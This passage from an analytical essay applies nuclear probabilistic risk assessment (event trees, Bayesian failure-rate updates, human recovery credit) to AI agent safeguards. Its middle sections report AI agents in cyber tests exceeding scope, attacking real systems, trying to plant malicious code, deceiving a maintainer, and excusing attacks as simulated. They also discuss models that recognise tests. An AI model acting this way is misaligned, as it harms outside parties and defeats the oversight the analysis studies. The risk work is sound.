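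Other software calculates the exact answer with a binary decision diagram, which splits the tree into paths that cannot occur together and adds up their probabilities. Smith and colleagues point out that this leaves no easy way to add recovery actions afterwards. With cut sets, an analyst can give recovery credit to one combination of failures and not another. For example, someone might correct a wrong setting within minutes, while a software flaw could take days to fix.

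None of these methods corrects a false assumption of independence. In the test of 1,000 actions, that assumption made the estimated risk too low by a factor of four, while the rare-event approximation changed it by about one percent.

### What two-way branches leave out

Each safeguard in the example works or fails once, at a fixed point in the sequence. The reactor company Framatome lists two-way branches and fixed branching times among the limitations of classical PRA. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan illustrates how much such trees can leave out. In *When Model Meets Reality*, Ma (2013) traced the three damaged reactors through linked event trees built for a similar American plant.

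Units 2 and 3 followed the same path through the event tree for a complete loss of AC power, but their cooling lasted for different lengths of time. One system cooled Unit 2 for nearly 70 hours, while the same system at Unit 3 failed after about 21 hours and a second system took over until hour 36. The model classified the releases from all three reactors as early, but Ma thought those from Units 2 and 3 might count as late, because they began after the first evacuations had finished. The reactors also affected each other. An explosion at Unit 1 opened a panel in Unit 2's building and made it harder to restore power.

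Ma concluded that the model described the accident "very reasonably", although the real events were far more complicated. This is some evidence that two-way trees can capture the main course of an accident. But Ma chose the paths after the accident, so the comparison doesn't show that analysts would have considered those paths likely beforehand.

For an AI agent, partial failure may be the most common problem. Suppose the monitor halts a deletion after half of the customer records are gone. If the analyst counts this as a success, the tree omits the harm, but counting it as a failure equates it with a complete miss and probably overestimates the risk. The company needs at least a written rule for classifying such cases, for example that the monitor counts as working only if it halts the action before anything outside the workspace changes.

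The tree represents timing with a single number. The response team's 0.2 depends on how fast the team acts compared with how fast the damage occurs, so it would change if the agent worked twice as fast.

Trees also represent loops poorly. Suppose an agent tries again each time the monitor halts it, up to five attempts in all, and the monitor has an independent 0.1 chance of missing each attempt. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, which raises the frequency of the severe outcome to about 0.008 a year. Analysts can avoid the loop by counting every attempt as an initiating event, which gives the same answer with about 82 initiating events a year instead of 20. If they kept the frequency at 20 and ignored the retries, their estimate would be about four times too low.

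Safeguards that depend on each other create a different kind of loop. At a reactor, a diesel generator may need cooling water from a pump that runs on the generator's own electricity. In an AI system, the monitor might need a logging service that shuts down whenever the monitor stops. The fault tree for each failure then includes the other failure, so the tree never ends. Analysts have to break the loop, and under the NRC's checklists, reviewers confirm that doing so has not removed any important cut sets.

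Finally, the tree handles one action at a time. Twenty actions spread over a year and 20 on the same afternoon have the same yearly frequency, but a team that can deal with one agent may not be able to deal with 20 at once. If each of the 20 agents causes $60 million in losses, the total is $1.2 billion, yet the tree counts them as 20 cases of lesser harm because the example defines a severe outcome by what a single action sets off. To account for the combined effect, analysts would need to treat a burst of actions as an initiating event with its own tree and threshold for total harm.

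### Dynamic event trees and Bayesian networks

Dynamic event trees represent more of this detail. In an ordinary event tree, the analyst fixes the order of events in advance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* explains that in a dynamic event tree, a simulator runs the accident forward and creates a branch whenever the system reaches a state where more than one outcome is possible. The simulation determines the order and timing of events, and a system can change state several times.

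*Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study*, by O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues (July 2026), proposed a common test case for such methods. It starts with a reactor losing all AC power. The batteries run out between two and eight hours later, power may return at any time, and operators need time to notice and diagnose a failure before they can act. Each scenario needs its own physics simulation run and a probability model for every uncertain event, and O'Leary and colleagues note that many dynamic methods require a lot of computation.

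In the AI example, the single probability of 0.2 for a late response would be replaced by at least three distributions: how long the team takes to learn of the action, how long it takes to shut the agent down, and how long before the damage is severe. If each distribution needs a typical value and a spread, analysts would have to estimate at least six numbers instead of one. They would also need a simulator. They could probably simulate a queue of alerts and the people working through it, but they have no equivalent of reactor physics for predicting what an agent will do next. Even for engineered systems, *Dynamic methodologies for reliability and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)* (Aldemir, 2008) found that static trees remained the most popular method because they were simple to use and easy to explain.

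Bayesian networks are better suited to dependence than to timing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a way to capture complex dependencies between events in a system. Suppose 20 percent of the company's out-of-scope actions come from malicious instructions and the rest are mistakes. The monitor misses 30 percent of the malicious ones and 5 percent of the mistakes, so its overall miss rate is still 0.1. Containment fails for 13 percent of the malicious ones and 3 percent of the mistakes, so its overall failure rate is still 0.05.

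When the monitor misses an action, the network updates the probability that the action was malicious from 0.2 to 0.6. The probability that containment will fail is then (0.6 × 0.13) + (0.4 × 0.03) = 0.09, nearly double the figure in the event tree. The network calculates this conditional probability from the common cause, so nobody had to estimate it directly.

The drawback is again the number of parameters. Making all four safeguards depend on the source of the action takes nine probabilities instead of four. Allowing for partial failure takes more. If each safeguard can work, partly work or fail, and only full success ends the path, the event tree needs 30 probabilities. A network with the same three states, in which each safeguard depends on all those before it, needs 80. Analysts can reduce that number by leaving out links they believe are weak, but each omission adds an assumption of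 independence.

The company could not fill in most of these numbers from its own records. With the example's base figures, only two actions a year get past the monitor, and only one every ten years gets past containment and tests the response team.

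## Estimating and updating failure rates

Like the company in the example, reactor analysts have few failure records, because one plant's safety equipment seldom fails. They therefore combine the records of many plants, then adjust the result using a particular plant's own record. The same calculations work for AI, but their main assumption, that future trials will resemble past ones, is hard to satisfy.

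### Pooled data from the nuclear industry

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, collects data on equipment failures at American plants. *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024) describes how the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, code this data, remove proprietary details and publish industry averages. They reanalyse the data periodically and use the revised rates in the NRC's risk models, which cover every operating American plant. At six model updates a year, revised rates can take about 11 years to reach all 67 models. In 2024 the NRC was working to increase the number of updates to twelve a year.

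Analysts can use a plant's own record to update the estimated failure rate of its emergency diesel generator, which has to start when the plant loses outside power. In this invented example, the industry average is 0.004 failures per start, which analysts treat as equivalent to two failures in 500 starts. The real industry record would be much longer, but analysts give it less weight because generators differ from plant to plant. This plant has recorded three failures in 200 starts. Adding the two records gives five failures in 700 starts, or about 0.007 failures per start.

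Suppose also that the plant loses outside power once in 25 years and has a 0.1 chance of failing to restore it in time. With the earlier failure probability of 0.004, the frequency of core damage on this path was 0.04 × 0.004 × 0.1 = 0.000016 a year, or once in 62,500 years. With the updated probability of 0.0071, it is about once in 35,000 years. If the next revision lowered the industry average to 0.003, the plant's failure probability would fall from 0.0071 to 0.0064, even though nothing at the plant had changed.

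Old records are useful only if they describe the equipment the plant has now. The NRC's handbook tells reviewers to check that a model represents the plant as built and as operated, including recent changes to equipment and procedures.

AI developers have no comparable pool of data. Building one should be easier in one respect, because every copy of a model version is identical, while two generators of the same make wear differently. But companies give their agents different tasks and permissions, and much of the data would go out of date when the next version is released.

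### Two Bayesian updates

Both standard updates start from a prior, a probability distribution describing what analysts believed about a failure rate before seeing the new data. For AI systems, the prior often has to come from expert estimates.

The beta-binomial update is for failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which a safeguard has to work. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and carries about as much weight as *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. After *k* failures in *n* new trials, the analyst adds the counts:

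$$\text{Beta}(a, b) \rightarrow \text{Beta}(a + k,\; b + n - k), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a + k}{a + b + n}$$

In the example, the company's prior for the monitor's miss rate is Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 0.1. The monitor then misses three of 12 tests, so the posterior is Beta(4, 18), with a mean of 4/22, or about 0.18. This is slightly closer to the 0.25 miss rate in the tests than to the prior mean, because the prior has the weight of only ten tests.

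For events over time, such as out-of-scope actions, analysts use the gamma-Poisson update. A Gamma(*α*, *β*) prior is like having seen *α* events in a period of length *β*. After *x* more events in time *T*,

$$\text{Gamma}(\alpha, \beta) \rightarrow \text{Gamma}(\alpha + x,\; \beta + T), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\alpha + x}{\beta + T}$$

The company's prior is Gamma(2, 0.1 year), which has a mean of 20 actions a year. It then records seven actions in half a year, which lowers the mean to 9/0.6, or 15 a year. The prior has little influence because it is equivalent to only about five weeks of observation.

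With both updates, and the other three safeguards unchanged, the frequency of the severe outcome is

$$15 \times 0.18 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0027 \text{ a year}$$

The updated estimate is about a third higher than the original 0.002 because the monitor's three misses raised it by more than the lower than expected frequency of out-of-scope actions reduced it.

With only twelve tests, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior. A company very confident in its monitor might start from Beta(10, 90), which has the same mean of 0.1 as the original prior but counts as 100 trials. The same tests would then give a mean miss probability of 0.12. A prior of Beta(0.5, 0.5), which counts as a single trial, would give 0.27. Even with the original prior, the 90 percent range for the miss probability runs from about 0.07 to 0.33.

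The count of seven actions may also be too low, because it includes only those that somebody detected. If the monitor misses 18 percent of actions and no other log records them, the true number was probably eight or nine.

Jackson and colleagues see Bayesian updating as a way to refine AI risk estimates with benchmark results, staged attacks and real incidents. Only some of this evidence can go directly into the formulas. An analyst can count a staged attack on the monitor as a trial of the monitor. To use a benchmark score for hacking skill, which doesn't test any safeguard, the analyst would need a separate argument about how much that skill raises a failure probability.

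### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the monitor had missed nothing. If its true miss probability is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, as it does in the earlier bound of 3/*T* for *T* years without an event. Twelve tests without a failure would show only that the miss probability is below about 0.22. (The approximation gives 0.25 because it is inaccurate for so few tests.) To get a bound of 0.0001, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

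In the original event tree, 0.0001 was the probability that an out-of-scope action ends severely. The company can't check this figure by waiting, since 30,000 actions at 20 a year would take 1,500 years. Testing the four safeguards separately takes only 30, 60, 15 and 30 clean tests, or 135 in total, to establish bounds of 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1. But multiplying these bounds to get 0.0001 assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and the saving of almost 30,000 tests depends on that assumption.

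Butler and Finelli objected to a similar shortcut in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Some engineers hoped to make aircraft software extremely reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the aircraft would be in danger only if several versions failed together. Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities gives a tiny number, but that number is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that confirming independence would require the same impossibly long tests the method was supposed to avoid.

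Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to derive a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and analysts have little other evidence, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only about one half. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that software meets the aviation requirement of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that evidence from good development practice or experience with similar programs was too weak to establish such a low failure rate.

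A target of 0.0001 failures per run is much less demanding than one in a billion, and testing an AI against it may be affordable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run on one very difficult cybersecurity test. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, and many could be done at the same time. Testing to a bound of one in a billion would cost about $500 billion.

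Trials have to be independent and resemble real use, and for moderate targets this may be a bigger obstacle than running enough of them. Running one scenario 30,000 times provides good evidence about that scenario but very little about any other.

### Ten runs out of 122

Even a simple count of failures can require a lot of judgement, as one test shows. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents on a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it.

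Ten in 122 is 8.2 percent. Updating a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every possible rate as equally likely, gives a mean of 8.9 percent and a 95 percent range of about 5 to 14 percent.

AISI counted 19 separate actions in those ten runs, but an analyst should count failures by run instead. Once an agent has started deceiving a maintainer, its next few deceptive messages are part of the same failure. AISI says that the 19 cases clustered into a few connected behaviours, mostly from one agent's sustained activity. A run has a clear start and end, and either contains an unsanctioned action or doesn't, as the beta-binomial update requires.

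The overall rate also mixes seven models that behaved very differently. AISI's figures imply this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (upper bound about 7%) |

The overall rate of 8.2 percent does not match the rate in any of these rows. It would probably have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less.

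Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and other material online for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs may therefore have resulted from an earlier one, so the true range is wider than 5 to 14 percent.

The test conditions matter even more, because most of them probably made unsanctioned actions more likely than in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise appear unsolvable within its scope. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks in scope but did not tell agents how they could use the internet. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely unsanctioned actions would be in other settings.

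If the company in the example applied AISI's 8.2 percent rate to its two million runs a year, it would predict 164,000 out-of-scope actions instead of 15. That rate is better understood as a conditional probability, given open internet access, no filters and a nearly impossible task. If one in 100,000 of the company's runs met all those conditions, they would contribute about 1.6 actions a year.

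The rate also depends on what testers count as a failure. In a separate set of cybersecurity tests, AISI defined cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of those runs, whereas it acted against outside targets in 3 percent of the July runs.

The choice of denominator can matter even more than the definition. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which the models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed some transcripts of tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else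 of similar severity. Six runs in 141,000 is about four in 100,000, while seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million. The rate falls by a factor of almost 3,000, mainly because the wider search included many transcripts in which such an incident could hardly have happened.

### When the next version behaves differently

Both Bayesian updates assume that the new trials have the same underlying failure rate as the old ones. A generator changes slowly enough for that assumption to be reasonable over a few years, but a developer can replace a model within months.

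After the July incident, AISI built a simulated test of whether models would attack outside software projects during a cybersecurity exercise. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people use. An AI model wrote 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts at the exercise had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times, with the cyber classifiers off and other AI models simulating the environment. They ran the oldest model, GPT-5.5, on only some of the scenarios.

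Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. An analyst who had used Sol's rate for Astra would have underestimated Astra's rate by a factor of more than four.

The gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but the percentages are less precise than they would be with 500 independent runs per model. The five runs of each scenario tend to turn out alike, so the effective number of trials is between 100 and 500. HiBayES, an AISI statistical tool, uses hierarchical Bayesian models for this kind of nested data. The choice of scenarios also affects the comparison. The 100 scenarios include the ten in which Astra had gone out of scope most often in early tests, and Astra attacked in 26 of the 50 runs on those ten. If the 29.2 percent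 covers all 100 scenarios equally, Astra attacked in about 27 percent of runs on the other 90, so this selection explains little of the gap.

A small change in the instructions mattered more than the change of model. When Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra attacked in 4 of 49 runs on the same ten scenarios, down from 26 of 50, a reduction by a factor of about six.

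The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's safety overview also describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. The evaluations behind the overview included a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

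These results need not conflict, since Astra could be more careful on ordinary work and less careful when an exercise seems impossible. But they mean that a model has no single failure rate. The published figures for Sol alone are 3, 6.3, 12.6 and 48 percent, depending on the task, the instructions and the definition of failure. An analyst has to choose the test that most resembles the company's own use, though probably none will be very close.

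A new model can also change a safeguard's failure rate, even if the safeguard stays the same. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Sol failed on every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs. The results show that a clean record can quickly become irrelevant, though they don't show that real companies would fall as easily, because the network had no human defenders and AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards. If containment had held in all 60 of the company's tests against an agent running on Sol, the upper bound of 0.05 would apply only to agents running on Sol.

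### Models that recognise tests

A pump responds to a test start as it would to a real one, but a language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

The usual concern is that a model will behave better in tests than in use. Suppose a model recognises a share *s* of its tests and never fails in those, but fails with probability *p* in the rest and in real use. After *n* clean tests, the upper bound becomes

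$$p \leq \frac{3}{(1 - s)\,n}$$

If the model recognises 90 percent of tests, 30,000 tests without a failure count as only 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.001 instead of 0.0001. If it recognises all of them, a clean record gives no bound. Testers rarely know what share of tests the model recognises, because it can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

Tests can also overestimate a failure rate. In AISI's simulations, Astra sometimes justified an attack by pointing out that its targets were simulated. If this was the real reason, the 29.2 percent overestimates how often it would attack in use. Souly and colleagues think that awareness of the simulation may have contributed to the attacks, but could not determine how much of the increase from Sol to Astra it explained. Astra's stated reason may also have been an excuse, because it attacked targets that it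 had earlier described as probably real and sometimes claimed to have found errors in the simulation that did not exist.

Anthropic tested this more directly by replaying parts of the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model had repeatedly said it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but generally continued. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. So for Mythos 5, a failure rate measured in simulation might be a fair guide to the rate in a similar real situation.

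That conclusion is harder to draw for the newer models. In a simulated version of the same incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In a real environment they might well have stopped, or they might have wrongly claimed that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

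More realistic simulations reduce the problem but don't remove it. Souly and colleagues' simulator detected when the tested model noticed an error, then went back and corrected the error. This makes the test harder to recognise, but it depends on the model revealing that it has noticed.

### Discounting, retesting and monitoring

Analysts can allow for change by giving old data less weight. They multiply the old counts by a weight *w* between zero and one, then add the new counts. Suppose Sol attacked in 6.3 percent of 500 runs, and Astra then attacked in 6 of 20 runs of the same test. At full weight (*w* = 1), the old data would largely determine the combined rate, which would be 7.2 percent. With *w* = 0.02, the old data would count as ten runs, and the combined rate would be 22 percent.

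Analysts choose *w* by judgement, and they can use different weights for different numbers in the tree. In the example, the probability that an employee gives the workspace a wrong setting depends on the company's staff and procedures, so old records remain useful after a new model arrives. The monitor's miss probability depends on how the agent behaves, so its old records may be almost useless. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reports, which effectively gives that work a weight of zero.

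Retesting each version avoids having to guess how much weight to give old test results, but evaluators must repeat the tests for every release. They can reduce this work by stopping a test once the answer is clear enough. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable. Stopping early saves the most trials when failures are common, because showing that a failure rate is below 0.0001 still takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

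Retesting also finds only the kinds of failure the tests cover. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its incidents. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of being real and no solution within its scope, and it has since added one. AISI likewise turned its July incident into a set of 100 simulated scenarios, which *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) used to study unsanctioned attacks by several models.

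Monitoring the system in use provides data from actual operating conditions, so the company doesn't have to simulate them. The company could count out-of-scope actions separately for each version and set a threshold for investigating whether the rate has changed. At a rate of 15 a year, it should expect an average of 1.25 a month, and five or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 100. If five occurred in the month after an update, the company should stop using the old rate.

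Monitoring detects a failure only after it has started, sometimes days later. The agents in AISI's tests acted between 25 and 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to track the tests as they ran, so it discovered the agents' actions through general security monitoring of data leaving its systems.

Releasing a new version gradually limits the damage it can do, but the company also collects less data. Suppose the company gives the new version 1 percent of its runs for a month, or about 1,700 runs, and sees no out-of-scope actions. The upper bound is then about one action in 560 runs, roughly 240 times the old rate of 15 in two million. If the new version's true rate were ten times the old one, the trial would have only about a 12 percent chance of producing at least one out-of-scope action.

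## Giving credit for recovery and mitigation

In the example, only one out-of-scope action every ten years reaches the response team, so the company can't wait for real cases to learn how often the team fails. Reactor analysts have the same difficulty with operators, who rarely face a real accident. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that the NRC's precursor programme nevertheless counted recovery actions, starting with its first reports, because operators would not just watch an accident unfold.

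Analysts therefore check whether people could carry out the action in that scenario, and give it no credit if they couldn't. Otherwise, they estimate the probability of failure from the time available and the mistakes people might make.

### Conditions for credit

The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) distinguishes recovery from repair. A recovery action works around a failure, for example by turning a valve by hand when its motor doesn't work, while a repair fixes whatever failed. Analysts seldom credit repairs, because the core would usually overheat before anyone finished, spare parts may be missing, and emergency procedures send operators to other equipment first. For an AI agent, revoking its access is a recovery action. Retraining the model to stop the behavior is a repair, and would almost certainly take longer than the few hours the company has.

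Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, list what operators need before an analyst can credit their actions. For the company's response team, the conditions would be:

- a cue that survives the failure, such as a customer's complaint when the monitor has missed the action
- enough time to diagnose the problem and shut the agent down before the damage is severe
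- a written procedure that covers this kind of case
- access to the controls, which the team might lose in a network outage
- enough trained people on duty, including at night
- working equipment, including any service that the shutdown command depends on

If one condition is missing, Xing and colleagues set the probability of failure to 1, however well the team meets the others. In the company's event tree, this would raise the frequency of the severe outcome from 0.002 to 0.01 a year.

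The NRC allows a few exceptions. Operators may not need a procedure for a simple action that any trained person could do, and analysts can credit a repair if they know exactly what broke and someone could fix it quickly, for example by replacing a fuse. Analysts have to record the reasons for each exception.

The company also needs evidence that it meets the conditions. In *Transmittal of Preliminary ASP Analysis of Palo Verde 2 Event for Licensee Peer Review* (1994), the NRC invited a plant's owner to claim credit for equipment or actions that the agency had overlooked in its analysis of an incident. The owner could claim only measures that had existed at the time of the incident, and had to support each claim with documents such as procedures, diagrams, training records and an analysis of the time available. By this standard, a company that writes its shutdown procedure after an incident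 can credit it in the next assessment but not in its analysis of that incident.

### Comparing the time needed with the time available

Suppose the time the response team needs to shut an agent down, counted from the first alert, has a lognormal distribution with a median of 2 hours and a log standard deviation of 1. Like the company's other figures, these are invented. A lognormal distribution suits response times because it has a long tail: most responses are fairly quick, but a few take many times longer than usual. The team fails if it needs more time than it has:

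$$P_t = P(T_{\text{needed}} > t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *t* is the time available, *m* is the median time needed, *σ* is the log standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the damage becomes severe about 4.6 hours after the alert, the probability of failure is 0.2, the figure in the event tree. If the team has only one hour, the probability is about 0.76, and the frequency of the severe outcome rises to about 0.0076 a year, or once in 130 years.

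The team is equally fast in both cases. The time available would shrink to one hour if a new model did the same damage 4.6 times as quickly, or if the alert arrived 3.6 hours late.

The time available is usually uncertain too, so Xing and colleagues compare the distribution of the time needed with a distribution of the time available, rather than with a fixed deadline. If the time available is also lognormal, with a median of 4.6 hours and a log standard deviation of 1, the probability of failure is about 0.28. Using only the typical deadline would miss the cases where the damage happens unusually fast.

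The NRC made a calculation of this kind for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where a steam generator tube broke in March 1993 and reactor coolant leaked at about 240 gallons a minute. Operators suspected a broken tube but needed about an hour to confirm it. One radiation monitor showed a sixth of the true level, and the plant's safety system had automatically cut off two others. The diagnostic procedure relied only on current readings, and an earlier alarm had cleared by the time operators reached the relevant step. They needed three hours to isolate the damaged generator.

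The NRC's analysts estimated a probability of 0.04 that operators would have failed to identify the broken tube in time. They took the observed response time of one hour as the median of a lognormal distribution, used a textbook value for the spread (equivalent to a log standard deviation of about 0.7), and assumed that 3.5 hours were available. However, the median came from a single response, which might have been unusually fast. With a median of two hours, the same calculation gives 0.21.

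A response time also means little unless the analyst says which event it is measured from. In *Application of Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment to a Seismically-Induced Internal Flood Event*, Jankovsky, Denning and colleagues (2016) simulated an earthquake at a hypothetical reactor and assumed that operators would start setting up a portable pump as soon as they knew the main system had failed. The operators would have no chance of getting the pump running in the first hour, a 54 percent chance by the second hour and a 90 percent chance by the fourth. But for some relief valves, the response time was measured from when operators tried to open them and found that they didn't respond. Similarly, an AI company might not discover that its command for revoking credentials doesn't work until it first needs to use it.

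The company's lognormal distribution has no minimum time like the pump's first hour. It gives the team a 2 percent chance of finishing within 15 minutes, which is too high if the engineer on call takes half an hour to log in. Jankovsky and colleagues assumed the recovery curves in their study, and think a real analysis would need practice runs that include the stress and obstacles of the actual event. For the company, this would mean unannounced drills, some at night, in which the monitor raises no alert.

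Time also limits the credit for a second attempt. Suppose the team tries to stop the agent's run, gives up after 2 hours and starts revoking its credentials, which takes just as long on average. The first attempt fails with probability 0.5. The second has only 2.6 hours left and fails with probability 0.4, so both fail with probability 0.2, the same as if the team had kept trying the first method. An analyst who gave each attempt the full 4.6 hours would multiply 0.2 by 0.2 and underestimate the probability as 0.04. The NRC warns analysts to assume less time and fewer people for each later recovery, and normally lets them credit the recovery of only one failed component in a system.

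### Estimating human error

A team with plenty of time can still misread an alert or revoke the wrong credentials. Xing and colleagues add the probability of such mistakes, *P_c*, to the probability of running out of time:

$$\text{Human error probability} = P_t + P_c$$

The company's 0.2 includes only the first term. If the team also had a 0.05 chance of making a serious mistake, its failure probability would be 0.25, and the severe outcome would occur 0.0025 times a year.

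One of the oldest methods for estimating the probability of such mistakes is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. The analyst divides a job into small steps and looks up a base probability of error for each one. For example, the probability of skipping an item in a long written procedure with check-off boxes is 0.003. The analyst then adjusts the base probability for the working conditions. Extreme stress multiplies it by five for a skilled operator working step by step, which gives 0.015.

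SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC uses to analyse incidents, has just two base values: 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies the base value by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and how well the organisation works. Suppose the company's team has to diagnose a moderately complex problem (a factor of 2) under high stress (2) with a poor procedure (5). The combined factor is 20, and the simple product is 0.2. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H uses a formula that keeps the result below 1:

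$$P = \frac{N M}{N(M - 1) + 1}$$

where *N* is the base value and *M* is the combined factor. Here it gives 0.17. An analyst who has already calculated *P_t* should leave the factor for available time at its normal value, because otherwise a shortage of time would count twice.

These base values describe people who run nuclear plants. Xing and colleagues, for example, assume a control-room crew that has trained together and has fixed roles. A few engineers who join a call at 3 a.m. to deal with an unfamiliar agent may do much worse. Without results from its own drills, the company has no good reason to start from 0.01.

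A much cruder approach is to put each recovery into one of a few classes. In the Palo Verde analysis, the NRC used four:

- 1.00 if the failure did not appear recoverable in time
- 0.34 if people could reach the failed equipment and recover it there, but not from the control room
- 0.12 if they could recover it from the control room, but not as a routine task
- 0.04 if recovery from the control room was routine and followed a procedure

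The NRC acknowledged that analysts and plant staff often disagreed about how likely a particular recovery was. It considered the classes adequate for ranking incidents, which is easier than estimating their absolute risk.

As with safeguards in general, multiplying human error probabilities can produce implausibly low numbers. Five separate checks, each with a failure probability of 0.05, would all fail about three times in ten million. The NRC's 2005 guide to good practice in human reliability analysis therefore suggests a lower limit of about 0.00001 on the combined probability of all the human errors in one cut set. Below that level, events that analysts don't usually model, such as an operator having a heart attack, could matter more than the errors they do model. For the five checks, the limit would raise the estimate by a factor of about 32. The NRC (2020) warned that its inspection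 procedure for shut-down reactors could produce values below the recommended levels when operator actions dominate the sequence, and allowed analysts to switch to a more detailed assessment.

The International HRA Empirical Study compared these methods with the performance of real crews. Fourteen crews of reactor operators dealt with simulated accidents at the Halden research centre in Norway, and teams of analysts tried to predict how they would do. In a straightforward version of one accident, a broken steam generator tube, one of the 14 crews failed to isolate the damaged generator within the time limit. In a harder version without the usual radiation alarms, seven failed. The analysts' estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. A later American study found substantial differences even between teams using the same method, and Xing and colleagues developed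 their own method partly to reduce this variation.

The trials also had too few crews to check the smallest probabilities. Fourteen successes out of 14 would show only that the failure probability is below about 0.19, so a trial of this size can't distinguish an action that fails one time in 20 from one that fails one time in 1,000. For an AI response team, where analysts have even less evidence, uncertainty by a factor of ten in either direction seems reasonable. The probability the company put at 0.2 could then be anywhere from 0.02 to 1, and the frequency of the severe outcome could be from 0.0002 to 0.01 a year.

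### When the response relies on the failed monitor

The response team acts only after the monitor has missed something, and it may rely on the monitor's logs to work out what happened. Swain and Guttmann's handbook contains formulas for adjusting an error probability when an earlier failure makes the next one more likely. If *N* is the probability of failure when the two are independent, the adjusted probability depends on which of five levels of dependence the analyst chooses:

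| Dependence | Formula | Response team's failure probability | Severe outcomes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.24 | 0.0024 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.31 | 0.0031 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

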